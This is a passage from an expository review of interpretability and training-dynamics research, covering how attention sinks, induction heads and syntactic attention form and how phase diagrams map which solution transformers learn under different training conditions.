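A head's attention weights add up to one, so a head that responds to something rare must distribute all its attention even when no token is relevant. It can keep its output small by attending to a token that contributes almost nothing. The first token is convenient for this because it is the only one that every token can attend to.

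Kaul and colleagues tested this by adding 1 to the bottom of the formula, which lets the shares add up to less than one. The first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%. They then combined the new softmax with OrthoAdam in GPT-2-style models, again with 130 million weights:

| Change | How often the first token got the most attention | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
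|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 515 | 142 |
| New softmax | 2% | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 42% | 446 | 20 |
| Both | 2% | 10 | 7 |

The new softmax removed the sink and much of the first token's excess, but left the outlier dimensions in other tokens. OrthoAdam did roughly the reverse. In a model with the Llama 2 architecture, however, the two causes did not act independently. OrthoAdam alone left the other tokens' kurtosis at 170, and adding the new softmax reduced it to 7.

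Making both changes greatly reduced the damage from compression. When Kaul and colleagues compressed an ordinary model with 1.4 billion weights to four bits per weight, its perplexity rose from 13 to more than 3,500. The perplexity of a model trained with both changes rose by less than 1.

### What moves a sink and what removes it

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, trained many small Llama-style models, varying the data, objective or architecture. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By this measure, 18% of heads had a sink under the original recipe.

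Changing the training data could move the sink. When the researchers replaced the first two tokens of every training sequence with random ones, the sink shifted to the second token. When they always put the same token in second or third place, the sink moved to that token. Models trained repeatedly on a much smaller set of text did not develop sinks.

The objective also affected how many heads had sinks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the share from 15% without it to 41% at a moderately high setting. At a very high setting the sinks disappeared, but the model also became much worse at predicting text. Removing all explicit information about token positions made little difference, with sinks in 20% of heads.

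Each token has a key, which helps determine how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Gu and colleagues gave every head an extra learned key with a value of zero. Sinks then formed on the extra key in 73% of heads, and no head had a sink on the first token. The extra key could not pass on any information, which supports the idea that sinks absorb unwanted attention.

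The clearest comparison tested the requirement that attention shares add up to one. With sigmoid attention, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others, fewer than 1% of heads had sinks. When the researchers rescaled these numbers to add up to one, 30% of heads had sinks. In models with a billion weights, replacing softmax with sigmoid attention without rescaling cut sinks from 45% of heads to 2.5%, with slightly worse predictions. The models without rescaling also had no massive activations, so this change could not show whether sinks and massive activations can occur without each other.

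### Two gates with different effects

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, came closer to separating them. They added gates, which multiply part of a calculation by numbers between 0 and 1, to models with 15 billion weights in total:

| Gate | Average largest activation | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% |
| On the values | 125 | 29.7% |
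| On each head's output | 94 | 4.8% |
| On the output, but the same for every input | 471 | 36.4% |
| On the output, but never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% |

The gate on the values removed most of the massive activations but left a substantial sink. The gate on the output removed both and also eliminated sinks in models with 1.7 billion weights, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Both gates improved predictions.

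The difference probably arises because a value gate depends on the token that supplies the information, while an output gate depends on the token that receives it. A value gate therefore cannot turn a head off for one later token and leave it on for another. An output gate can, and it can reduce the head's contribution to almost nothing however the attention is divided, so the head no longer needs a sink. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation, since a gate that cannot respond to the input, or cannot close, leaves the sink mostly intact.

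Qiu and colleagues concluded that attention sinks do not need massive activations. But the value gate also weakened the sink by more than a third, so it did not cleanly separate the two.

### Spikes without sinks, and sinks without spikes

Studies of finished models show how massive activations, or spikes, normally lead to sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the spikes in several families of models to a single layer. In that layer, the normalization and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, together enlarge the first token's values by a factor of hundreds. Attention sinks appear in the next layer, and the spike persists because later layers only add to the residual stream.

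*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains the link between outlier activations and attention sinks. Before attention, normalization divides a token's activations by their overall size. If a few of the first token's activations are enormous, the others become negligible, so the token looks almost the same whatever word it is. Attention heads can then use it as a fixed target.

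To find out whether any of this was necessary, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, changing the recipe each time:

| Change | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
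| Attention layers in place of feed-forward blocks | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |
| A gate on each head, controlled by the input | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Scoring only predictions at least 1,024 tokens into the text | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a spike in one cannot shrink the others. Using it removed nearly all of the spike but produced more sinks. Scoring only predictions far into the text left few sinks but made the largest activation ten times as large. Spikes and sinks can therefore each occur with little of the other, and perplexity hardly changed in either case. Each recipe was run once, which is enough to establish differences this large but not the one between 46.0% and 44.7%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a later paper on gated attention, treats the distinction between spikes and sinks as established.

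Sun and colleagues think attention sinks help some heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. This would explain why sinks became rarer when the training loss included only predictions with a long context.

Models trained without feed-forward blocks cannot form the usual circuit for spikes, but they still developed a smaller spike that built up over several layers. The single layer that Shi and colleagues identified is therefore part of how ordinary models produce spikes and sinks, but models can develop both without it.

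### Whether the outliers are useful

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue that outlier dimensions mainly serve to control the size of the other dimensions. A large value in one dimension makes normalization shrink all the others. The outlier itself contributes little, because its learned scale is often tiny (0.006 in one case, when the average was 1).

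To test this, they trained models with 2 billion weights. Capping values in the residual stream at 100 made training fail, and capping them at 1,000 raised the error slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. Adding a gate after normalization instead gave the model another way to adjust sizes. In a model that already had gated attention, this gate reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and lowered the error from 1.957 to 1.951. These differences in error are small for single runs, so the failed training is stronger evidence that the models relied on their outliers.

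This account may also explain why separate scales brought outliers back under OrthoAdam, since such scales make it easy for a model to use one coordinate purely for rescaling. But Kaul and colleagues removed the outliers without making predictions noticeably worse, so models can learn to work without them.

The results for DynamicTanh seem to conflict. Sun and colleagues found that it did no harm, but it raised the error by 0.259 in the 2026 experiments by Qiu and colleagues. The learning rate is a likely reason. Qiu and colleagues' DynamicTanh model trained successfully only at a rate of 0.0005, about a ninth of the rate for their ordinary model, while Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 for both their DynamicTanh model and their ordinary one. Normalization may therefore matter mostly because it allows faster learning. Comparing the two designs over the same range of learning rates could test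 this.

### A proof that some tasks need a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proved that softmax makes sinks unavoidable for one artificial task. Each sequence begins with a fixed marker and contains one trigger token later. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. Some heads in real models behave similarly, such as one Ran-Milo cites in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

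For a model with one attention layer, the proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the model has very low error but often gives ordinary tokens a noticeable share of attention where it should output zero.
2. Its output there can be close to zero only if its weights turn those tokens into almost nothing.
3. The same weights apply at the trigger. Two sequences that differ only in one of those tokens would therefore produce almost the same output there.
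4. The correct averages differ, so the model must make a substantial error on at least one of the sequences, which contradicts the first step.

Nearly all the attention must therefore go to the marker. For models with several layers, the proof shows only that at least one layer must have a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task perfectly without a sink, using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the shares add up to one. Small trained models matched the proofs, with strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

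The proof covers every seed, optimizer and training set, which no number of training runs could do. But it applies only to this task and to models made entirely of attention layers, so retraining is still necessary to find out whether the same cause operates in language models. Gu and colleagues' comparison is good evidence that it does. Ran-Milo notes that the argument extends to any rule under which the shares add up to at least some fixed amount and an extra token never increases another token's share. The version of sigmoid attention that developed sinks, in which the shares add up to one, meets both conditions.

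The successful ways of removing sinks are also consistent with the proof, because they avoid its conditions. Kaul and colleagues' softmax lets all the attention shares shrink towards zero, and an output gate can reduce a head's output to near zero after the shares are computed. Sun and colleagues, however, kept softmax and removed most sinks by changing only which predictions counted in training. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to models that perform the task and doesn't show that every language model will learn to perform it.

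## Preventing an internal structure from forming during training

In most of the experiments so far, researchers changed part of the training recipe and checked whether some property appeared. They can also block an internal structure from forming, or help it form sooner, and see what happens to an ability that normally appears at about the same time. If the ability depends on the structure, it should disappear when the structure is blocked and arrive early if the structure does. Observing ordinary training cannot establish this dependence, because a structure and an ability that always appear together may have a common cause.

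### Induction heads and in-context learning

Much of this work concerns induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Suppose a story mentions "the Dursleys" and later reaches "Durs". An induction head attends to the "leys" that followed the earlier "Durs" and makes "leys" a more likely next token. The same rule works for any tokens, so researchers detect these heads by giving a model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, then measuring how much each head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

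An induction head normally needs a second head in an earlier layer. To find an earlier "leys" when the current token is "Durs", it must match "Durs" against a key that records the preceding token. Keys in the first layer don't contain this information until a "previous-token head" adds it for later layers to use, so a standard one-layer model cannot form induction heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's error was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no such jump and formed no induction heads.

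Both changes might have happened because the models had just learned to combine their layers. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could include the previous token's key:

new key(j) = m × key(j) + (1 − m) × key(j − 1)

Here j is the token's position, and each head learns its own m between 0 and 1. The key for "leys" can now include information about "Durs" without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models showed the jump earlier than they had without it.

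A one-layer model cannot combine layers, so combining them cannot be necessary for the jump. But the change gives every head information about the previous token, which might help in other ways. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. They rated this experiment as weak evidence about large models, which may also have other mechanisms and come to rely on them later in training.

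### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tried to block induction heads in models with a billion weights to see whether the models could still learn tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

The altered objective left out the model's predictions of tokens that completed a repeat of an earlier token pair, which made up 31.7% of the training tokens. The model still received those tokens as input. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% on the test for induction-style attention at some point in training, compared with one in the altered model.

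In a control run, the training objective ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model continued repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the altered one. The altered model therefore copied poorly because of which positions its objective ignored, rather than how many.

The altered model nevertheless learned the other tasks at about the same time as the ordinary one. Average accuracy over 34 tasks was:

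| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen freely | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| None with the same answer as the question | 15.1% | 22.1% |

However, the altered model's score on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used got worse during training. The jump they saw was probably mostly a jump in copying, which improves predictions on a large share of ordinary text.

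The altered model may lead in the second row because it learned to avoid earlier answers, which helps when the examples never contain the right one. Its lead therefore does not show that it was better at learning from examples. At every position that counted, the correct token had never followed the current token before, so training penalized copying as well as not rewarding it. Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the most induction-style attention made the correct token less likely in the repetition test, compared with two in the ordinary model. The main comparison used one seed, but two further seeds on different hardware showed similar trends.

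In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to promote induction heads rather than prevent them. They mixed short random sequences, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights, keeping the amount of computation equal. Induction heads became more active, but performance on tasks with a few examples in the prompt did not consistently improve. Silencing the strongest induction heads did the most damage in models trained only on natural text, so the extra activity seems to have been largely redundant.

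### Which text produces induction heads

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) investigated what makes induction heads form. They generated training text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages while controlling frequency and reliability. Frequency was the share of tokens that had appeared earlier in the sequence followed by another token, and reliability was how often that same token followed again.

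They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination. When frequency was 0.1, induction heads formed at every tested reliability from 0.3 upwards. When reliability was 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces as many repeated pairs as the reverse (9% of tokens), but only the first combination produced induction heads. The approximate boundary was

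reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

The rarer recurrences are, the more reliable copying must be to be worth learning. If only 1% of tokens are recurrences, the required reliability is about 0.89.

On natural text, the timing depended on the number of sequences per update, B, and the number of tokens in each sequence, C:

tokens before induction heads appear ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Doubling B makes the heads appear after about 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. In each of six configurations repeated with three seeds, the heads appeared at similar times across seeds. A retraining experiment that changes B or C along with something else could therefore change when induction heads appear for reasons unrelated to its hypothesis.

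Researchers can also choose which tokens to emphasise by measuring a model's sensitivity to them. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, estimated how strongly each part of a small language model would respond if a given token counted slightly more in training. They collected these responses in a table, χ, so that a small change h in the token weights changes the model's internal measurements by χh. They then worked backwards from the change they wanted to the token weights that should produce it. In a model with 3 million parameters, giving more weight to the tokens linked to induction made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

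### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

Induction heads appear abruptly, although training changes the weights in small steps. To find out why, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues used clamping in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), holding chosen activity in the network at set values throughout training. Clamping can switch a part off, or supply it in finished form so the network only has to learn the rest.

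The experiment used a two-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks. Each training sequence showed pictures of two written characters with random labels, followed by a picture of one of the same two characters. The model had to give the matching label. It first learned to guess between the two labels, which gave 50% accuracy, and its accuracy later jumped to nearly 100%.

When the researchers supplied only the attention pattern of a previous-token head, the jump looked much the same. Supplying everything the head does shortened the jump from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation and left only the copying of the label to be learned, the error fell smoothly, with no plateau or jump. By supplying different combinations of parts, they identified three whose joint development produces the jump: passing on the previous token, matching the pictures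 and copying the label.

A simplified version of their toy model shows why three parts can produce a jump. Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a × b × c, and the correct output is 1. With the error defined as ½(1 − abc)², training pushes a upwards with strength

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three start at 0.1, the push on a is only about 0.01, because changing a has little effect while b and c are small. If b and c are already 1, the push is 0.9, about 90 times as strong. When all three start small, they grow slowly until they are large enough to speed up one another's growth.

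Clamping also showed why some data delayed the jump. Adding more classes of picture slowed only the matching part, and adding more labels slowed only the copying part. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a related test in a simplified transformer whose behaviour could be described by 19 quantities. When training could change only the three quantities that make up an induction head, the head formed slightly sooner.

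### Penalising attention to grammatical relations

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues blocked a different structure, syntactic attention, while training versions of BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. This structure consists of attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. In ordinary training it appears abruptly, and accuracy on BLiMP's grammar tests jumps soon afterwards.

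To control it, the researchers changed the objective to

prediction error + λ × (sum of the strongest attention between each pair of grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative λ rewards it. Averaged over three seeds, the results were:

| Syntactic attention | Error, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Error, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
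|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

Penalising syntactic attention throughout training made the models worse at both grammar and predicting words in general. General damage probably doesn't explain the lower grammar scores, because models rewarded for syntactic attention were even worse at predicting words, but their grammar scores didn't fall. The penalised models also had almost the same word-prediction error after 300,000 steps as ordinary models had after 100,000, but scored 62% on grammar instead of 74%. The size of that gap is uncertain, because there were three seeds and the 62% has a standard error of 5 points.

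It is less clear that the specialised heads themselves were the cause. The penalty discourages every head from attending strongly to grammatically linked words, so it also restricts information the model needs. To choose between "himself" and "themselves", for example, a model has to know which noun the word refers to. Chen and colleagues accept that the cause may be something closely associated with syntactic attention. Penalising attention between equally distant but unrelated words would be a useful control.

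Brief suppression seemed to help because syntactic attention competes with another strategy that relies more on distant context. Blocking syntactic attention let the models learn that strategy earlier. The benefit was small and no longer statistically significant by 300,000 steps. The researchers had also picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest error at 100,000 steps, which probably exaggerates the gain at that point. Poorly timed suppression had a larger, harmful effect. Models did worst when the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, just as they were acquiring the alternative strategy. After longer suppression, the usual surge in syntactic attention never came.

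### Why silencing a finished network can give a different answer

In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads from trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights reduced their performance on an artificial task to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, such a result does not show that the heads' formation caused the ability to develop.

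A trained network may fail when a part is silenced, even if it could have learned to work without that part, as Chen and colleagues also note. Silencing can also hide a part's importance when other parts do the same job. In Singh and colleagues' network, removing the strongest of eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy by about 1%, but that head alone reached 98%, as did the other seven together. When the researchers trained the network with only one of the eight active, it learned the task whichever head they chose, but more slowly than with all eight.

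The same flexibility limits what a blocking experiment can establish. If a network learns an ability while a structure is blocked, the structure is not necessary for learning that ability, but an ordinary network may still use it. Şahin and colleagues' altered model could have learned its tasks in a way that ordinary models rarely do. However, they found that another kind of head, which represents the task as a whole, still formed and mattered for performance, so the altered model kept at least part of the usual mechanism.

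A structure can also affect learning long after it forms. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well language models' predictions match the time people spend reading each word. The match improves early in training, then often gets worse, even as the models become better at predicting text. The turning point usually came at about the time specialised attention heads formed.

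If those heads directly caused the decline, silencing them should have restored the match, but the results varied with the model, the checkpoint and the reading data. When Aoyama and Wilcox instead suppressed the heads with a penalty during training, the later decline was smaller. They concluded that the formation of the heads changes what the model learns afterwards, and that switching the heads off at the end cannot undo this.

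## Mapping which solution is learned under which conditions

Most experiments so far compare only two or a few training recipes, which can mislead when an effect has a threshold. Water is liquid at both 20°C and 80°C, so someone who tried only those temperatures might conclude that heating cannot make it boil. The boiling point also depends on pressure, so a result from an open pan may be wrong for a pressure cooker. The effect of one training condition can likewise depend on another, as with filtering and added documents in Tice and colleagues' experiments.

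Physicists handle this with a phase diagram, which has temperature on one axis, pressure on the other, and lines where ice, water and steam meet. In research on neural networks, a phase diagram is a map of training conditions that shows which solution the network learns under each combination. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. Choose two or more conditions, such as the variety of the data and the length of training, and train networks across the combinations. If one condition is the length of training, the checkpoints of a single run fill a whole row of the map.
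2. Write down the candidate solutions as exact formulas.
3. Give the networks and the formulas the same inputs and measure how far apart their answers are.
4. Label each point on the map with the nearest candidate, and draw a boundary wherever the label changes.

The sweep of 11,000 networks for grid cells also varied many settings, but its best-known figure was an average over all of them. A phase diagram instead shows the results for different settings separately. Much of this work concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

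### Bursty data and rare characters

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, suspected that the statistics of natural text help language models learn to use examples in their input, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly require it. An unusual name tends to appear several times in one document and then not again for a long time, a property called burstiness. Word frequencies are also very uneven, with a few common words and many rare ones.

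They tested this with pictures of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight pictures with their labels, then a ninth picture for the transformer to label. A character's label never changed, so the network could memorise it. In bursty sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could look up the label instead. They tested looking up with new characters given random labels, and memory with familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence.

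Raising the share of bursty sequences made the networks better at learning in context and worse at recalling what they had memorized in training. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 while keeping 90% of sequences bursty had the same effect. The networks needed both burstiness and many rare characters to learn in context, so a researcher who varied only one of these could have found no effect. The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of the same size never learned in context from the same data.

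In these experiments every character was equally common, and no network was good at both skills. Networks learned both when the researchers made the frequency of the r-th most common character roughly proportional to 1/r, which is close to the pattern in natural language. These networks memorised the common characters and looked up new ones.

### Remembering tasks or solving them

Chan and colleagues could see whether a network used its input, but they had no formula for what it should answer. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem with exact formulas. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The transformer receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of an input x (also eight numbers) and an output

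y = w·x + noise

where w·x means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The network must predict the output for the next x. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random and used only those in training.

One way to do this is to remember all the training tasks and work out which of them fits the examples. The best such predictor estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks:

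estimate = sum over tasks of wᵢ × exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) ÷ sum over tasks of exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error that task i would make on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other way is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits w to the examples directly and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero:

estimate = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

X holds the example inputs, y their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression makes no use of the training tasks.

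For example, suppose that each task is a single number w, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = 3, and the noise variance is 0.25. A new task has a true w of 5 and gives the examples x = 1, y = 5 and x = 2, y = 10. The remembering predictor compares the total squared errors, 80 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 3, and estimates w as almost exactly 3, the nearer training task. Ridge regression estimates 25 ÷ 5.25, or about 4.76.

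Remembering the training tasks always gives the lowest possible training error. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved this way and performed badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved gradually towards ridge regression. With tens of thousands, they matched it on unseen tasks, although their training error was higher than remembering would have given.

Every network in this comparison received 128 million training sequences regardless of the number of tasks, so that networks with more tasks didn't also get more training. But each task got fewer sequences as the number of tasks grew, from about 2 million with 64 tasks to only 3,900 with 32,768. The networks with many tasks might have failed to memorize them merely because each one appeared too rarely in training.

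Raventós and colleagues therefore doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences without adding tasks. The extra training made the networks less like ridge regression with 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, but more like it with 32,768 or more. The effect reversed at the same number of tasks whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or more steps. Too few sequences per task would not explain this reversal, since more sequences should then have favoured remembering at every number of tasks.

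The threshold depended on the rest of the training setup. It roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, and weight decay lowered it. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network wider or deeper raised it.

### Many similar tasks or a few different ones

Even a large set of training tasks can contain only similar ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) kept linear regression but controlled how widely the tasks were spread. They treated each task as a direction, represented by a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They drew training tasks from a cap around one pole and set the angle from the pole to the cap's edge. They then tested the networks on tasks near the opposite pole.

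Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it, while those trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere. An optimal predictor that assumed every task lies in the cap would do badly at the opposite pole, because it would never choose a task outside the cap. The networks trained on wider caps generalised because they had not learned that restriction.

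In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so these networks trained on tasks from nearly the whole space. But the threshold was also near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%. The threshold did not depend on the number of layers either, although adding noise to the outputs raised it to about 135 degrees.

Goddard and colleagues then combined this angle with the number of tasks, training 480 networks at 12 angles and 10 numbers of tasks, with four networks for each combination. The map had three regions:

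- With too few tasks for the width of the cap, networks did badly on new tasks even inside the cap.
- With many tasks in a narrow cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it.
- With many tasks in a wide cap, they handled both.

The boundary of good performance at the opposite pole was diagonal, so the number of tasks a network needed depended on how widely the tasks were spread. Researchers who varied only the number of tasks in a narrow cap could have concluded that more tasks never help a network generalise beyond its training range.

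### Four algorithms on one map

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, used a problem closer to predicting text. A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They created between 4 and 2,048 chains with ten states each, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. A network could recall a training chain or estimate the probabilities afresh, and could do either by counting single states or pairs of neighbouring states:

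| | Counting single states | Counting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling | Find the training chains that visit states about as often as this sequence does | Find the training chains that make the same moves as this sequence |
| Estimating | Predict each state as often as it has appeared | Predict what has usually followed the current state |

Estimating from pairs is the only one of the four that works well on new chains. Its formula for the chance of moving from state i to state j is

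(1 + number of moves from i to j) ÷ (10 + number of moves from i)

If state A has come up 20 times and B has followed it 8 times, the estimate is 9 ÷ 30, or 0.3.

The researchers used two tests to find the boundaries between regions. The first was to shuffle a sequence, which destroys information about pairs but leaves the single counts unchanged, so it harms only networks that use pairs. The second, which detects recall, was to give the network a sequence from a new chain and check whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains. Direct comparisons with the four formulas gave the same regions.

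The resulting map shows training time from left to right and the number of training chains from bottom to top. Networks trained on few chains recall those chains, at first from single counts and later from pairs. Networks trained on many chains estimate from single counts and then switch abruptly to estimating from pairs. A network trained on 64 chains also starts by estimating from single counts and changes to pairs, but after about 1,000 steps it gradually shifts to recalling the training chains. Its error on new chains falls and then rises.

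The late change happens because recall from pairs gives the lowest error on the training chains. The training error falls smoothly throughout, so it doesn't reveal that the network is losing its ability to handle new chains. Park and colleagues could predict this decline by describing each network as a weighted mixture of the four algorithms and fitting the weights using only the training chains. The same mixture gave the right error on new chains.

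The map changed when the network or its training data changed. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before it learned to estimate from pairs. When the chains had two states instead of ten, networks almost never learned to do this, even with 2,048 chains. When each token stood for a move as well as a state, recall from single counts no longer appeared under any of the mapped conditions.

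### Checking the map inside the network

Networks can give the same answers by different methods, so a map based on outputs may hide differences in how they work. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, repeated the Markov-chain experiment and also measured attention. The first layer spread attention over the whole sequence in networks that counted single states, but attended to the previous state in networks that counted pairs. The two pair-counting methods differed in the second layer, where estimating used an induction head and recalling spread attention over the whole sequence.

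The boundaries around the pair-counting methods matched those drawn from the outputs. Attention did not clearly separate the two single-count methods, so the researchers told them apart by tracing how information passed between the layers. In a recalling network, the second attention layer averages information about pairs into a summary of the sequence. To test their account of recall, the researchers replaced this summary with one from a different chain's sequence, and the network predicted as if its input had come from that chain.

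Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below about 94, networks memorised the chains and never formed an induction head. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they formed one but eventually switched to recall. Above 7,000, they are predicted to keep estimating no matter how long they are trained. The researchers extrapolated the upper threshold from how quickly the time before the switch grew as they added chains. Another method, based on the share of chains memorised, gave about 5,000.

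At the lower threshold, whether a network formed an induction head depended on the random seed. Of 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, some formed one early and the others still had none after 50,000 steps. With only one run per point, the measured boundary would have shifted slightly each time the experiment was repeated.

The researchers suspected that this threshold depends on a race between memorising and forming the induction head. More chains take longer to memorise, but the induction head takes about as long to form. To test this, they slowed only the part of the network that becomes the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. When they instead gave the network the identity of the chain behind each sequence, which speeds up memorising, the threshold rose about tenfold. These interventions are stronger evidence for a race than the map alone, since other mechanisms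 could produce the same threshold.

### Predicting the boundaries

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict the whole map from a trade-off between how well a solution fits the training data and how complex it is. They considered one remembering and one generalising predictor in each of three problems: linear regression, labelling items, and guessing the next ball from an urn. They treat a network as a mixture of the two, in which the share of remembering is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−η)) and

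η = γ × N^(1−α) × (error of generalising − error of remembering) − complexity penalty

complexity penalty = log 2 × (C_rem^β − C_gen^β)

Both errors are on the training tasks. N is the number of training steps, and C is the size of each predictor's program and stored data after compression. Remembering usually fits better, but it has to store every task, so its C grows with the number of tasks. When N is small the penalty dominates and the network generalises. As N grows the better fit counts for more, and remembering takes over. The boundary lies where η = 0, which gives the time of the takeover:

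N = [complexity penalty ÷ (γ × difference in error)]^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the takeover happen four times as late. Extra tasks should therefore delay the takeover more than proportionally, and the results from the networks broadly matched this prediction.

The researchers fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the points on each map and tested the formula on the rest. Over 72 maps, it predicted the networks' answers very accurately, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression (1 would be perfect). Park and colleagues' mixture needs separate weights at every point, which would mean more than 900 fitted numbers for many of these maps. The formula does the same job with three, so it has captured a real regularity.

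It is less clear whether they explain it. The held-out points came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so the test mostly required filling gaps in a known map. Wider networks memorised more, but the formula matched this only after the researchers fitted a smaller β for each width. Compressed size is also a rough guide to what is hard for a transformer. In three of the maps for labelling, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit.

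The interventions by Gibson and colleagues are a harder test of Wurgaft and colleagues' formula. Slowing one part of a network moved the boundary without changing either predictor's program or its error on the data. The formula could account for this only through its fitted constants. Removing one hidden layer from a simplified version of the recall circuit lowered the circuit's upper threshold tenfold, which suggests that limited capacity sets that threshold. The formula therefore describes the result of the competition well but does not identify what in the network determines it.

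Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, came closer to an explanation for the urn problem, which they describe as documents on different topics. With D topics, a vocabulary of V words and N documents of T words each, they calculated that the best possible learner's extra error, compared with knowing the topics exactly, is about

D × (V − 1) ÷ (2 × N × T)

Remembering twice as many topics takes twice as much text. The generalising solution belongs to a family with only V² numbers to learn, where V is the number of words in the vocabulary, however many topics there are. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is 1,024 numbers, against nearly 16,000 for remembering, which explains why generalising comes first. Trained transformers matched both predictions with no fitted constants. The calculation requires knowing exactly how the data was generated, so it doesn't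 yet extend to ordinary text.

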